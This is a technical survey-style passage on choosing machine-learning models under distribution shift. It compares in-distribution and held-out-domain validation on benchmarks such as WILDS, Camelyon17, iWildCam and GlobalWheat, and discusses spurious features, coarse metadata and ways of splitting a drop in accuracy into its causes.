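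Zhang and colleagues then created stronger shifts on purpose. In one experiment, they added a false clue to each intensive care record, which was a copy of the patient's outcome, and reversed some of the copies. They reversed 0%, 10% and 20% of the copies in the three training regions, 50% in the validation set, which made the clue useless there, and 90% in the South.

With ID validation, ERM scored 0.305 in the South, far worse than guessing, because the models relied on the clue. With the validation site, it scored 0.678, still well below the roughly 0.87 it reached without the clue. When the error rates in training were 20%, 30% and 40%, using the validation site raised the score only from 0.694 to 0.697. When the error rates averaged 50%, both ways of choosing a model gave 0.865.

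Another experiment changed how often men and women in each region or collection had the outcome. With sex left out of the model's inputs, using the validation site raised ERM's score for predicting deaths from 0.766 to 0.778 and lowered its score for predicting pneumonia from 0.640 to 0.624.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for the shifts they created, selection on a validation site is better in almost all cases. They note that this was to be expected, because they had placed the validation site between the training sites and the test site. On the unmodified data, most of the differences are in the opposite direction.

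### Changes in what a feature means

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in training and testing but predict the label differently, as with the false clue and the coloured digits. In a diversity shift, the test data contain features that the training data lack, such as an unfamiliar drawing style. Ye and colleagues estimated both kinds and found that one dominates in most of the datasets they examined. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17.

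They used different selection rules for different datasets, mostly to match earlier work. They also argue that ID validation may be unsuitable under correlation shift, for the same reason that it favours a skin cancer classifier relying on surgical ink. The table gives ERM's test accuracy.

| Selection rule | Dataset and ERM accuracy |
|---|---|
| ID validation | PACS 81.5, Office-Home 63.3, TerraIncognita 42.6 |
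| OOD validation | Camelyon17 94.7, NICO (animals and vehicles in varied settings) 72.1 |
| Oracle | Colored MNIST 29.9, CelebA (photos of faces) 87.2 |

Each dataset has only one rule, so these results cannot show which rule is better. They do show that selection is limited by the candidate models available. On Colored MNIST, ERM reached only 29.9% accuracy even when the model was chosen using labels from the test domain. If every candidate relies on colour, the chosen model will too, whatever validation set is used.

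Other training methods can produce better candidate models, but their accuracy then depends heavily on the selection rule. IRM reached 60.2% on Colored MNIST in the same experiment, twice the accuracy of ERM. In DomainBed's version of the dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 67.7% for IRM with oracle selection, 52.0% with ID validation and 40.3% with leave-one-domain-out validation. With ID validation, IRM beat ERM by half a percentage point.

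Ye and colleagues' Camelyon17 figure is 24 points higher than the ERM result in WILDS, although both use OOD validation. They started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which may explain much of the gap.

### Why the results differ

The experiments give the two rules different training data, which affects how fair each comparison is. In the table, "available" means every labelled domain except the test domain.

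| Experiment | Domains available | ID rule's final model trained on | Held-out rule's final model trained on | Change from using held-out domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, Camelyon17 | 4 | 3 | 3 | +4.5 points |
| Koh and colleagues, iWildCam | 275 | 243 | 243 | +1.2 points |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ERM | 2 to 5 | all | all | −3.4 points, or −1.5 without Colored MNIST |
| Napoli and White | 3 to 9 | all | all but one | +0.9 points |
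| Zaveri, reviews and PACS | 3 | all | all | −0.5 to −0.1 points |
| Zaveri, fixed rule | 3 or 9 | all | all | +0.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, unmodified data | 3 or 4 | all but one | all but one | −0.02 to −0.01 in AUROC |

A developer who uses ID validation has no reason to keep a labelled hospital out of training. Koh and colleagues kept one out under both selection rules, so their ID models trained on one hospital fewer than they could have. This isolates the effect of selection but probably overstates the practical value of holding out a hospital. In Napoli and White's control experiment, training without one hospital lowered the Camelyon17 score by 2.9 points. A similar loss in WILDS would offset much of the 4.5-point gain there.

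The most realistic comparison is between training on every domain with in-distribution (ID) validation, and validating on held-out domains before retraining on all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this comparison, as did Zaveri, and neither study found a reliable gain from holding domains out.

With three training domains, holding one out removes a third of them, and one unusual domain has a large effect on the average score. Neither problem is serious when the domains are hundreds of cameras. But having many domains did not guarantee a gain. The fixed rule lost slightly on SVIRO with nine car models available, and OOD validation made no difference in WILDS on Amazon or Py150, which have thousands of domains.

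A better selection rule can improve on ID validation by at most the gap between the model ID validation picks and the best candidate. In DomainBed, ERM with ID validation was 2.1 points below the oracle. The corresponding gap was 5.4 points for Napoli and White, who had looked for large gaps. On Zaveri's design datasets, ID validation was only 0.9 points below the best of the 64 configurations. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

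A larger search may include better candidates, but it also gives more of them a chance to score well by luck, especially when there are only a few held-out domains. In DomainBed, searching more than 20 configurations did not significantly improve the results. Zaveri searched 100 with three training domains and found no gain. Choi and colleagues searched 500 on iWildCam and did find a gain, but they also used a much larger pre-trained network, so the gain may not have come from the larger search.

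## When does the validation domain predict the test domain?

A validation hospital is useful for choosing a model if the candidates that do better there also do better at the test hospital. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, the candidates that did better at the validation hospital did worse at the test hospital.

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with Group DRO, IRM and CORAL, the three methods that use domain labels in training. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

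| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

IRM and CORAL were the two best methods at the validation hospital and the two worst at the test hospital. A developer who chose by validation score would have picked one of them and scored 6 points (IRM) or 11 points (CORAL) below ERM at the test hospital.

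The validation scores are too close together to establish that the ranking of ERM and CORAL reverses between the validation and test hospitals. If the runs are independent, the 1.3-point gap at the validation hospital has a standard error of about 1.1, so the two methods may be equally good there. The 10.8-point gap at the test hospital has a standard error of about 3.2 and is much harder to attribute to chance. The validation scores therefore did not predict the large difference at the test hospital.

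Koh and colleagues compared runs with the same method and hyperparameters but different random seeds, and found that accuracy varied far more at the test hospital than at the validation hospital. Early stopping partly explains this, because they kept the checkpoint from each run that scored best at the validation hospital, which evened out the scores there but not at the test hospital.

Some models did well at both the familiar and the new hospitals, but Koh and colleagues concluded that developers could not reliably identify them from the training and validation data. Comparing single runs would make this harder, because ERM results at the validation hospital had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Two runs with the same settings would typically differ by about four points.

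### Cameras and years

*Improving Baselines in the Wild* found a weak link between validation and test scores on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset. The researchers chose checkpoints from the same training runs by either accuracy or macro F1 on the validation cameras. The checkpoints chosen by accuracy were 66.6% accurate on those cameras, against 64.1% for those chosen by macro F1. On the test cameras, the checkpoints chosen by accuracy were slightly less accurate, at 68.6% against 69.0%.

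Some of that 2.5-point lead was bound to disappear because the researchers had picked the checkpoints for their high accuracy on those same photos. They also point out that the validation cameras differ from both the training and test cameras, so an improvement on the validation set may not carry over to the test set.

On FMoW, the satellite dataset, the researchers' repeat of the WILDS baseline had higher worst-region accuracy than the original in validation (50.2% against 48.9%) but lower accuracy in the test (31.4% against 32.3%). With three runs each, both differences could be noise. Larger improvements in validation did carry over to the test. To get them, the researchers reduced the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each weight update, then tripled the learning rate and saved checkpoints more often.

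| Batch size | Familiar years, average accuracy | Validation years, worst region | Test years, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 59.8 | 50.2 | 31.4 |
| 32 | 60.4 | 51.0 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 61.3 | 52.4 | 34.4 |
| 20, higher learning rate | 63.9 | 52.5 | 34.8 |

The four settings ranked in the same order on the validation years, the test years and the familiar years, so a developer could have found the best setting without an OOD validation set.

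### How many validation domains are enough?

In an invented example, configuration A is 1 point more accurate than configuration B on average over all hospitals, but the difference varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer validates on $n$ randomly chosen hospitals and picks the configuration with the higher average. If the differences follow a normal distribution and there is no other noise, the probability of picking A is

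$$P(\text{pick A})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{3}\sqrt n\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Validation hospitals | Chance of picking A | Chance that the pick is the better one at a single new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 56% |
| 16 | 91% | 61% |
| 32 | 97% | 62% |

Choosing a model using one validation hospital is only a little better than tossing a coin, however many slides the hospital supplies. The developer would need about 25 hospitals to pick A 95% of the time. If A's average lead were larger, at 3 points, the developer would pick A 84% of the time with a single hospital.

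The values in the last column are lower because the test hospital also varies. A is better than B at only 63% of hospitals, so even a developer who knew that A was better on average would choose the worse model at more than a third of them. An experiment with one test hospital can therefore make a good selection rule look bad or a bad one look good. This may be one reason Zaveri's rule, which used held-out scores, beat ID validation on only 5 of 14 test domains.

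Validation domains that resemble each other provide less information than the same number of independent domains. If the differences between models A and B had a correlation of 0.2 between any two of 32 validation cameras, perhaps because the cameras were all in one park, the 32 cameras would provide only as much information as about $32/(1+31\times0.2)\approx4.4$ independent ones.

Each iWildCam camera also records few species. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found fewer than five of the 182 classes at half of the 323 cameras. Macro F1 therefore depends heavily on which rare animals happen to pass the validation cameras.

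### Rejecting bad models and finding the best one

A validation domain can be useful for detecting models that fail but still be poor for choosing among those that work. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, for example, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell handwritten threes from fives. The training digits were red or blue, the validation digits were purple, and the test digits were green.

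Lewis and colleagues proposed two versions of contrastive pre-training that put more weight on telling apart images from the same domain. For each version, they tried 40 combinations of two settings and chose the one with the highest average accuracy on purple digits across five seeds. The table compares their choices with the other combinations. The averages and correlations are new calculations from their published results.

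| | Domain-weighted negatives | Domain-weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Green accuracy, chosen combination | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| Green accuracy, best combination | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| Green accuracy, average of the ten best on purple | 82.5 | 79.8 |
| Green accuracy, average of all 40 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| Correlation between purple and green, all 40 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Correlation between purple and green, ten best on purple | −0.17 | 0.35 |

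Over all 40 combinations, the purple scores predict the green ones very well, and much of this comes from the combinations that failed. In each version, 13 combinations scored below 60% on purple digits, and nearly all of these were also close to guessing on green digits. Validation on purple digits was good enough to reject them, which is why the chosen combinations did much better than the average of all 40.

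Among the ten combinations that scored best on purple, the correlation is weak or absent. For domain-weighted negatives, a random pick from those ten would on average have done slightly better than the chosen combination. The chosen combinations scored 6 to 8 points below the best of the 40 test scores, but this gap is somewhat inflated because the best score is partly luck. Standard contrastive learning, for which Lewis and colleagues tried ten settings, largely did not have this problem.

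The colours may explain why the link is weak. Purple is a mixture of red and blue, while green relies on a colour channel that is nearly empty in the other three domains. A network could perform well on a mixture of familiar colours and still perform badly on a new one.

A high correlation across a varied set of models is therefore weak evidence that developers can use a validation set to pick the best one. To check a validation set, developers should calculate the correlation among models they would seriously consider using, or measure how far the chosen model falls short of the best.

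### When familiar data would do as well

On many datasets, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's score on familiar data against its score on shifted data. They rescaled both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the function above. This stretches differences near 0% and 100% but keeps the models in the same order. The points often fell close to a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for.

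| Dataset | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on the similar photos of CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pre-trained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line but not away from it. Where this holds, ID and OOD validation sets rank the candidates similarly, and the ID set is usually the better choice because an OOD set takes a domain out of training. But these figures, like the correlations for the coloured digits, cover both weak and strong models, so the best few may still be ranked in the wrong order.

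iWildCam is less regular. Pre-trained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the strength of the penalty on large weights changed the relationship again. Two networks with the same score on familiar cameras could then differ on new ones, which gives held-out cameras something to add. Choi and colleagues' search on iWildCam included this penalty, which may help to explain why they gained 2.5 points from OOD validation.

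Miller and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the line must appear. There are two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the $d$ features of each example are normally distributed around $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In the new domain, the centre $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of $\Delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

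$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With many features, the right-hand side is close to zero, so accuracy in the old domain almost completely determines accuracy in the new one. For example, if $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%, so their ranking stays the same.

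The result depends on the shift $\Delta$ being independent of the classifier. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so moving the data in that direction hardly affects its predictions. The linear relationship can fail if the shift changes a feature that some candidates use and others ignore. For example, a new stain changes colour, and tumour detectors may differ in how much they rely on colour.

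The linear relationship can also weaken if the spread of the data changes more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photos. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photos.

### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the familiar hospitals had no precise linear relationship with accuracy at the test hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the test hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship. Heavily altering the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

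They suspected that similar images were partly responsible, and tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing many different photos with altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the variation much more than doing it to the training set. Camelyon17's test squares, which come from only ten slides, may likewise contain far less independent information than the same number of unrelated squares would.

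Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy at the training hospitals can be inversely correlated with accuracy at the test hospital on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten epochs with ten seeds. The inverse correlation appeared among the retrained versions of nearly all ten networks.

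The effect was easier to see when Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of models. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the test hospital first rose and then fell, so a developer using ID validation would choose a model past the peak.

The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and included only the versions trained for ten epochs. These models formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy but very different test accuracy. A plot that mixes finished models from many runs can therefore hide the trend that matters for early stopping. They did not use the fourth hospital, so their experiment does not show whether OOD validation would have found the peak.

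Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including one where the task was to classify research abstracts from a different period. These experiments used standard networks and well-known training methods, so the pattern does not depend on the diversity penalty. They say it is hard to estimate how common the pattern is. They suggest that mild shifts tend to produce a rising line, larger shifts no clear trend or a falling line, and extreme shifts uniformly poor results, but they call this ordering informal.

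### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Researchers disagree about what the straight lines mean. The lines may show that most real shifts leave the ranking of models intact, which would be good news. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that they reveal a gap in the benchmarks. If a benchmark contained features that helped on familiar data but hurt on new data, models that used them would score higher on the first and lower on the second, and the line would disappear. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes such features, and find that most of the leading datasets they examined still show the line.

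Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. It could therefore miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. As with the surgical ink in the skin cancer example, a held-out hospital would expose this shortcut only if its images included enough patients without the tube.

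A straight line for a whole test set can also hide groups of examples that behave differently. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method to find subsets of test data on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. Because the researchers searched for this pattern, the size of the subsets does not show how often it would occur in a ready-made group, such as one hospital's patients. But the result shows that a model with good average accuracy can be a poor choice for some of the people or places in the test set.

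### What a held-out domain adds

When in-distribution (ID) data cannot rank the candidate models, the ranking has to come from a held-out domain. This works only if models that do better at the validation hospital than expected from their ID scores also do better than expected at the test hospital.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, measured this for language models. The task was to decide how two sentences are related, for example whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a small sample from one dataset and tested checkpoints on seven others. For each checkpoint $t$ and test set $k$, they predicted the score $s_t^k$ from the ID score and calculated how far the actual score was from the prediction. They then correlated these differences between test sets:

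$$e_t^k=s_t^k-f^k\big(s_t^{\text{ID}}\big),\qquad \rho^{k,m}=\operatorname{corr}\big(e^k,e^m\big).$$

A positive $\rho$ means that one test set helps choose a checkpoint for the other, beyond what the ID score provides. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these correlations. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models did not have stronger correlations.

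High accuracy on one new dataset did not guarantee high accuracy on another. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on one collection of sentence pairs, was 86.0% accurate on a second collection and 49.7% accurate on a third, where guessing would score 50%.

These datasets probably differ more than hospitals do. Different teams built them for different purposes, and some designed theirs to catch models that rely on shortcuts. The models were also trained on at most 128 examples. Two hospitals with similar equipment and patients could be much more likely to share the same best model, but a developer with only one held-out hospital can't check this.

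## Where is recorded metadata too coarse?

Slides differ between hospitals because laboratories stain them differently, scan them on different machines and receive tissue from different patients. Developers split by hospital because records usually include the hospital but often omit these causes.

Napoli and White argue that recorded metadata is only loosely tied to the causes of a shift. The metadata for a tumour slide may include only the hospital, and the metadata for a wildlife recording may include only the location, although the weather and the equipment also affect the recording.

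Holding out a domain tests how a model handles a cause of distribution shift only if that cause differs between the held-out domain and the training domains. The test helps a developer choose a model for the test domain only if the cause differs in a similar way there. For example, if a held-out hospital uses the same scanner as the training hospitals, its data can't be used to test how models handle a new scanner.

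### An example with two scanners

In an invented example, a developer has trained two configurations of a tumour detector at hospitals that all use scanner 1.

| Configuration | Accuracy on scanner 1 | Accuracy on scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 84% |

The validation hospital also uses scanner 1, so the developer picks A, which leads there by 4 points. The test hospital uses scanner 2, on which A does 24 points worse than B. The developer followed the procedure correctly, since the validation hospital was absent from training. Labelling more slides from that hospital would only have made the developer more confident in A.

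Validation data from both scanners could have changed the choice. If a share $p$ of the validation slides comes from scanner 2, the two accuracies are

$$\text{A: } 92-32p,\qquad \text{B: } 88-4p,$$

and B is ahead once $p$ exceeds 1/7. One hospital with scanner 2 among six equally large validation hospitals would be enough to change the choice, but one among eight would not.

### What changes with each field in WILDS

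Most of the fields in WILDS stand in for several causes at once. Koh and colleagues name most of those in the table.

| Dataset | Field | What can change with it |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | camera | light, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation, how often each species appears |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | staining, scanning, patients |
| RxRx1 | experimental batch | temperature, humidity, reagent concentration, cell type |
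| OGB-MolPCBA | scaffold | molecular structure, from which chemists compute the field |
| GlobalWheat | continent | wheat variety, planting density, lighting, sensor |
| CivilComments | identity mentioned | nothing new, because every identity also occurs in training |
| FMoW | year | buildings, environment, share of images from each region |
| PovertyMap | country | economy, culture |
| Amazon | reviewer | products bought, writing style, use of the star scale |
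| Py150 | code repository | which library functions the programmers call |

Every camera trap has its own background and angle, so holding out any camera tests a model on a new background and angle. It tests the model on new weather or equipment only if the held-out cameras happen to differ in them. The mix of species can also differ between cameras. A low score at a new camera can therefore mean that the pictures look unfamiliar or that more of them show difficult species, and the camera's ID number is not enough to tell which.

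In RxRx1, the mix of cell types hid part of the effect of a new batch. ERM was 35.9% accurate on further images from the training batches and 29.9% accurate on new batches, an apparent drop of 6 points. Koh and colleagues then moved half of the test images into training, as they had for GlobalWheat. Accuracy on the test batches rose to 39.8%, so the drop caused by new batches was closer to 10 points. They attribute the difference between 35.9% and 39.8% mainly to the test batches having slightly more of the easiest cell type and fewer of the hardest.

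Some batch effects in RxRx1 are hard to separate from the effects of genes, even in principle. A richer growth medium makes cells multiply, and so does raising the activity of certain genes. A method that removed every trace of the batch could therefore also remove some of the biology the network is supposed to recognise.

The year an image was taken also doesn't identify what caused the images to change. Gradual changes, such as the spread of new buildings, will have begun by the validation years of 2013 to 2015, so a validation score can reflect their early effects. A sudden change in 2016, such as a switch to a different satellite, would not appear in the validation images, however many the developer labelled.

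### Which scanner did each hospital use?

The scanner example might apply to Camelyon17, a real dataset. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes how five Dutch medical centres supplied the slides. *From Detection of Individual Metastases to Classification of Lymph Node Status* (Bándi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018) gives the pixel sizes. The last column shows how many of the 100 slides released from each centre for training have each size of tumour. Macro-metastases are wider than 2 millimetres, micro-metastases are smaller, and isolated tumour cells are the smallest.

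| Centre | Scanner | Pixel size | Macro / micro / isolated cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud, Nijmegen | 3DHistech | 0.24 µm | 19 / 13 / 8 |
| Canisius-Wilhelmina, Nijmegen | 3DHistech, at Radboud | 0.24 µm | 15 / 10 / 11 |
| Rijnstate, Arnhem | 3DHistech, at Radboud | 0.24 µm | 11 / 22 / 7 |
| University Medical Center Utrecht | Hamamatsu | 0.23 µm | 15 / 8 / 2 |
| LabPON, Hengelo | Philips | 0.25 µm | 25 / 4 / 7 |

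Three of the five centres share a scanner. If a developer trained on two of these and validated on the third, the score would show how well the model handles that centre's staining and patients, but not how well it handles a new scanner. Utrecht and LabPON each have a scanner of their own, so a low score at either could come from the scanner, the staining or both.

A developer would need to know which centres WILDS holds out to tell which of these cases applies to it. The released data identify the centres by number, from 0 to 4. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, identify centre 1 as the WILDS validation hospital, and their centre 2 has 85,054 squares of tissue, as does the WILDS test set. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* also reproduced the official set sizes exactly from the centre numbers. But Siddique and colleagues note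 that no authenticated list links the numbers to hospital names, so it is not established whether the test hospital's scanner was new to the models.

There are 20 ways to pick one of the five centres for validation and another for the test, and the table groups them by scanner.

| Validation scanner | Test scanner | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| also in training | also in training | 6 |
| new | also in training | 6 |
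| also in training | new | 6 |
| new | new, but a different one | 2 |
| new | the same new one | 0 |

If the test hospital has a new scanner, the validation hospital cannot have the same one. Validation could then help choose a model for that scanner only if models that cope with one unfamiliar scanner also cope with another. This may matter little in practice, because staining appears to be the main difference between the hospitals.

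The hospital field also groups slides from different dates. Litjens and colleagues took the slides from operations between 2006 and 2016, and the exact years varied between centres. They say this did not affect the data's distribution or quality.

The "patient" field records artificial patients. Bándi and colleagues made each one from five slides, taken from different people at one centre, so that every centre would have a similar range of cancer stages. Canisius-Wilhelmina supplied 200 slides from 144 operations, so some operations must have supplied several slides, which then went to different artificial patients. A split by patient number can therefore put one person's slides on both sides. This may not happen among the ten slides per hospital in WILDS, but checking the patient numbers cannot rule it out.

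### Wheat sensors and growth stages

GlobalWheat has unusually detailed metadata, with a sensor and a growth stage for nearly every imaging session. WILDS splits the sessions by continent, which does not separate them by sensor. The counts below come from the published list of sessions. The last column, newly calculated from Koh and colleagues' results for each test session, shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on average when its training set contained no images from the test sessions.

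| Sensor | Training sessions | Validation sessions | Test sessions | Average loss in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld | 13 | 4 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Cart | 3 | 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| Gantry | 1 | 0 | 2 | 24.9 |
| Spidercam (hung from cables) | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tractor | 0 | 0 | 11 | 12.2 |

More than half of the test sessions used a camera mounted on a tractor, and no training or validation session did. As in the scanner example, validation could not cover the new equipment, but the model lost no more accuracy on the tractor images than on the others, where it lost 15.2 points on average. In the University of Queensland's sessions, six with tractors and five with handheld cameras, the model lost 8.0 points on the tractor images and 13.5 on the handheld ones.

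The largest losses were on images from two gantry sessions in Arizona, although the training data included a gantry in England. Koh and colleagues found the Arizona images difficult even for a model trained on some of them, because they have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat heads. Two gantries can evidently produce very different images, so "gantry" is also a coarse label.

Growth stage also seems to matter little. The wheat had just flowered in one of the 18 training sessions, but in three of the eight validation sessions and eight of the 21 test sessions. The average loss was 13.9 points in those eight test sessions and 13.5 in the other 13. Koh and colleagues reached the same view from four sessions at one site in Kansas, where losses were similar at every stage. They found that the site has a large effect but could not tell which of its features was responsible.

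### Groups hidden inside a domain

A domain's average score can hide groups of examples on which the model fails. The earlier search by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found such groups in several benchmarks. In the Camelyon data, one possible group is slides with small tumours. Rijnstate had twice as many slides with micro-metastases as with macro-metastases, while LabPON had about six times as many with macro-metastases. The algorithms that Bándi and colleagues analysed each detected fewer than 40% of the slides with only isolated tumour cells. Two hospitals could therefore get different scores from the same model even if their slides were stained and scanned identically.

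The type of breast cancer could define another group. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* notes that CAMELYON16, an earlier collection from two of the same centres, contains two known types, but that no information on type was available for CAMELYON17. Checking whether a model fails on one type in CAMELYON17 would therefore require going back to the hospitals' records.

The two classes are also groups, and average accuracy can hide a failure on one of them. Siddique and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network on images from three of the Camelyon17 hospitals. At the WILDS validation hospital, it recognised 92.6% of normal squares but only 25.3% of tumour squares. Its overall accuracy was 58.9%, the average of the two, because WILDS has equal numbers of each class.

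The paper's own network, Evidence Field, recognised 92.2% of the squares without tumour and 76.7% of those with tumour, for an accuracy of 84.5%. If only 5% of squares contained tumour, the convolutional network's accuracy would be 89.2% and Evidence Field's would be 91.4%. Evidence Field's lead would shrink from 25 points to 2, although the convolutional network would still miss three quarters of the tumour squares.

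*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology networks, reports that the tumour squares at each Camelyon17 hospital come mostly from two or three of its ten or so slides. The validation hospital's score on tumour squares therefore depends largely on two or three slides.

Because most slides have few tumour squares and a few have many, a network could also take a shortcut by recognising the slide and using it to guess the label. Recognising the hospital wouldn't help, because WILDS balances the two classes within each hospital. The shortcut would raise the network's score on an ID validation set, whose squares come from the training slides. It wouldn't help on slides from a held-out hospital, or on new slides from a familiar one. WILDS records the slide number, so a finer field than hospital is already available for dealing with this problem.

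Howard and colleagues' networks recognised where a slide came from by traces called hospital signatures, which can serve as a shortcut. Newer networks pre-trained on large collections of pathology images still transfer well between the Camelyon17 hospitals. *PRISM* tested eight pre-trained networks on all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals, training a classifier at one and testing it at the other. The seven pathology networks had average AUROCs from 0.966 to 0.995, while CLIP, which is trained on general images, had 0.849.

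The newer networks' features may still contain hospital signatures despite these scores. A signature does harm only if the classifier uses it, and in Camelyon17 the hospital does not predict the label. The same features could provide a shortcut on a task where the outcome is more common at some hospitals than at others.

### Dividing a drop in performance

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to explain a drop in performance by separating changes in the inputs from changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, the inputs change if a new hospital stains its slides more darkly, while the relationship changes if slides that look the same are more often cancerous there.

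The relationship can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. If the training hospitals have no dark slides, their data cannot show how often a dark slide there would be cancerous. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$ that favours inputs common to both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of input $x$ in the training data $P$ and the test data $Q$, then

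$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ under the training data's relationship between inputs and labels, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected error under the test data's relationship. The increase in error is the sum of three parts:

$$\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relationship}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.$$

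An invented example with three shades of stain shows how this works.

| Stain | Share in training | Share in test | Error, training relationship | Error, test relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 50% | 0% | 4% | – |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| Dark | 0% | 50% | – | 30% |

The error rises from 6% in training to 21% in the test. Only medium slides occur in both, so $S$ contains only those. Of the 15-point increase, 2 points come from a larger share of the harder familiar slides (8 − 6), 4 from the changed relationship (12 − 8) and 9 from the new dark slides (21 − 12).

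Nobody can list every possible real image, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. When the two sets are the same size, they weight each training example by the estimated probability that it came from the test set, and each test example by the estimated probability that it came from the training set. Examples that clearly belong to one set get little weight. The weighted errors estimate the two averages over $S$.

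They checked the method on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

- A model trained in West Virginia without data on education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship. Once the researchers added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland was 70%.
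- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed most of the loss to rare or new inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
- When young people were merely overrepresented in training, harder familiar inputs accounted for more of the loss. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, with no new data.

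The education example also shows a limit of the method, which detected that the relationship had changed but not that a missing input was the cause. The researchers would still have needed to know something about employment to think of education.

Cai and colleagues also applied the method to features inside a network. On FMoW, they compared ERM with DANN, which tries to remove differences between domains from those features. Changes in the features accounted for most of ERM's drop in performance. With DANN, the features differed less between domains, but their relationship to the labels changed much more, so DANN did no better overall.

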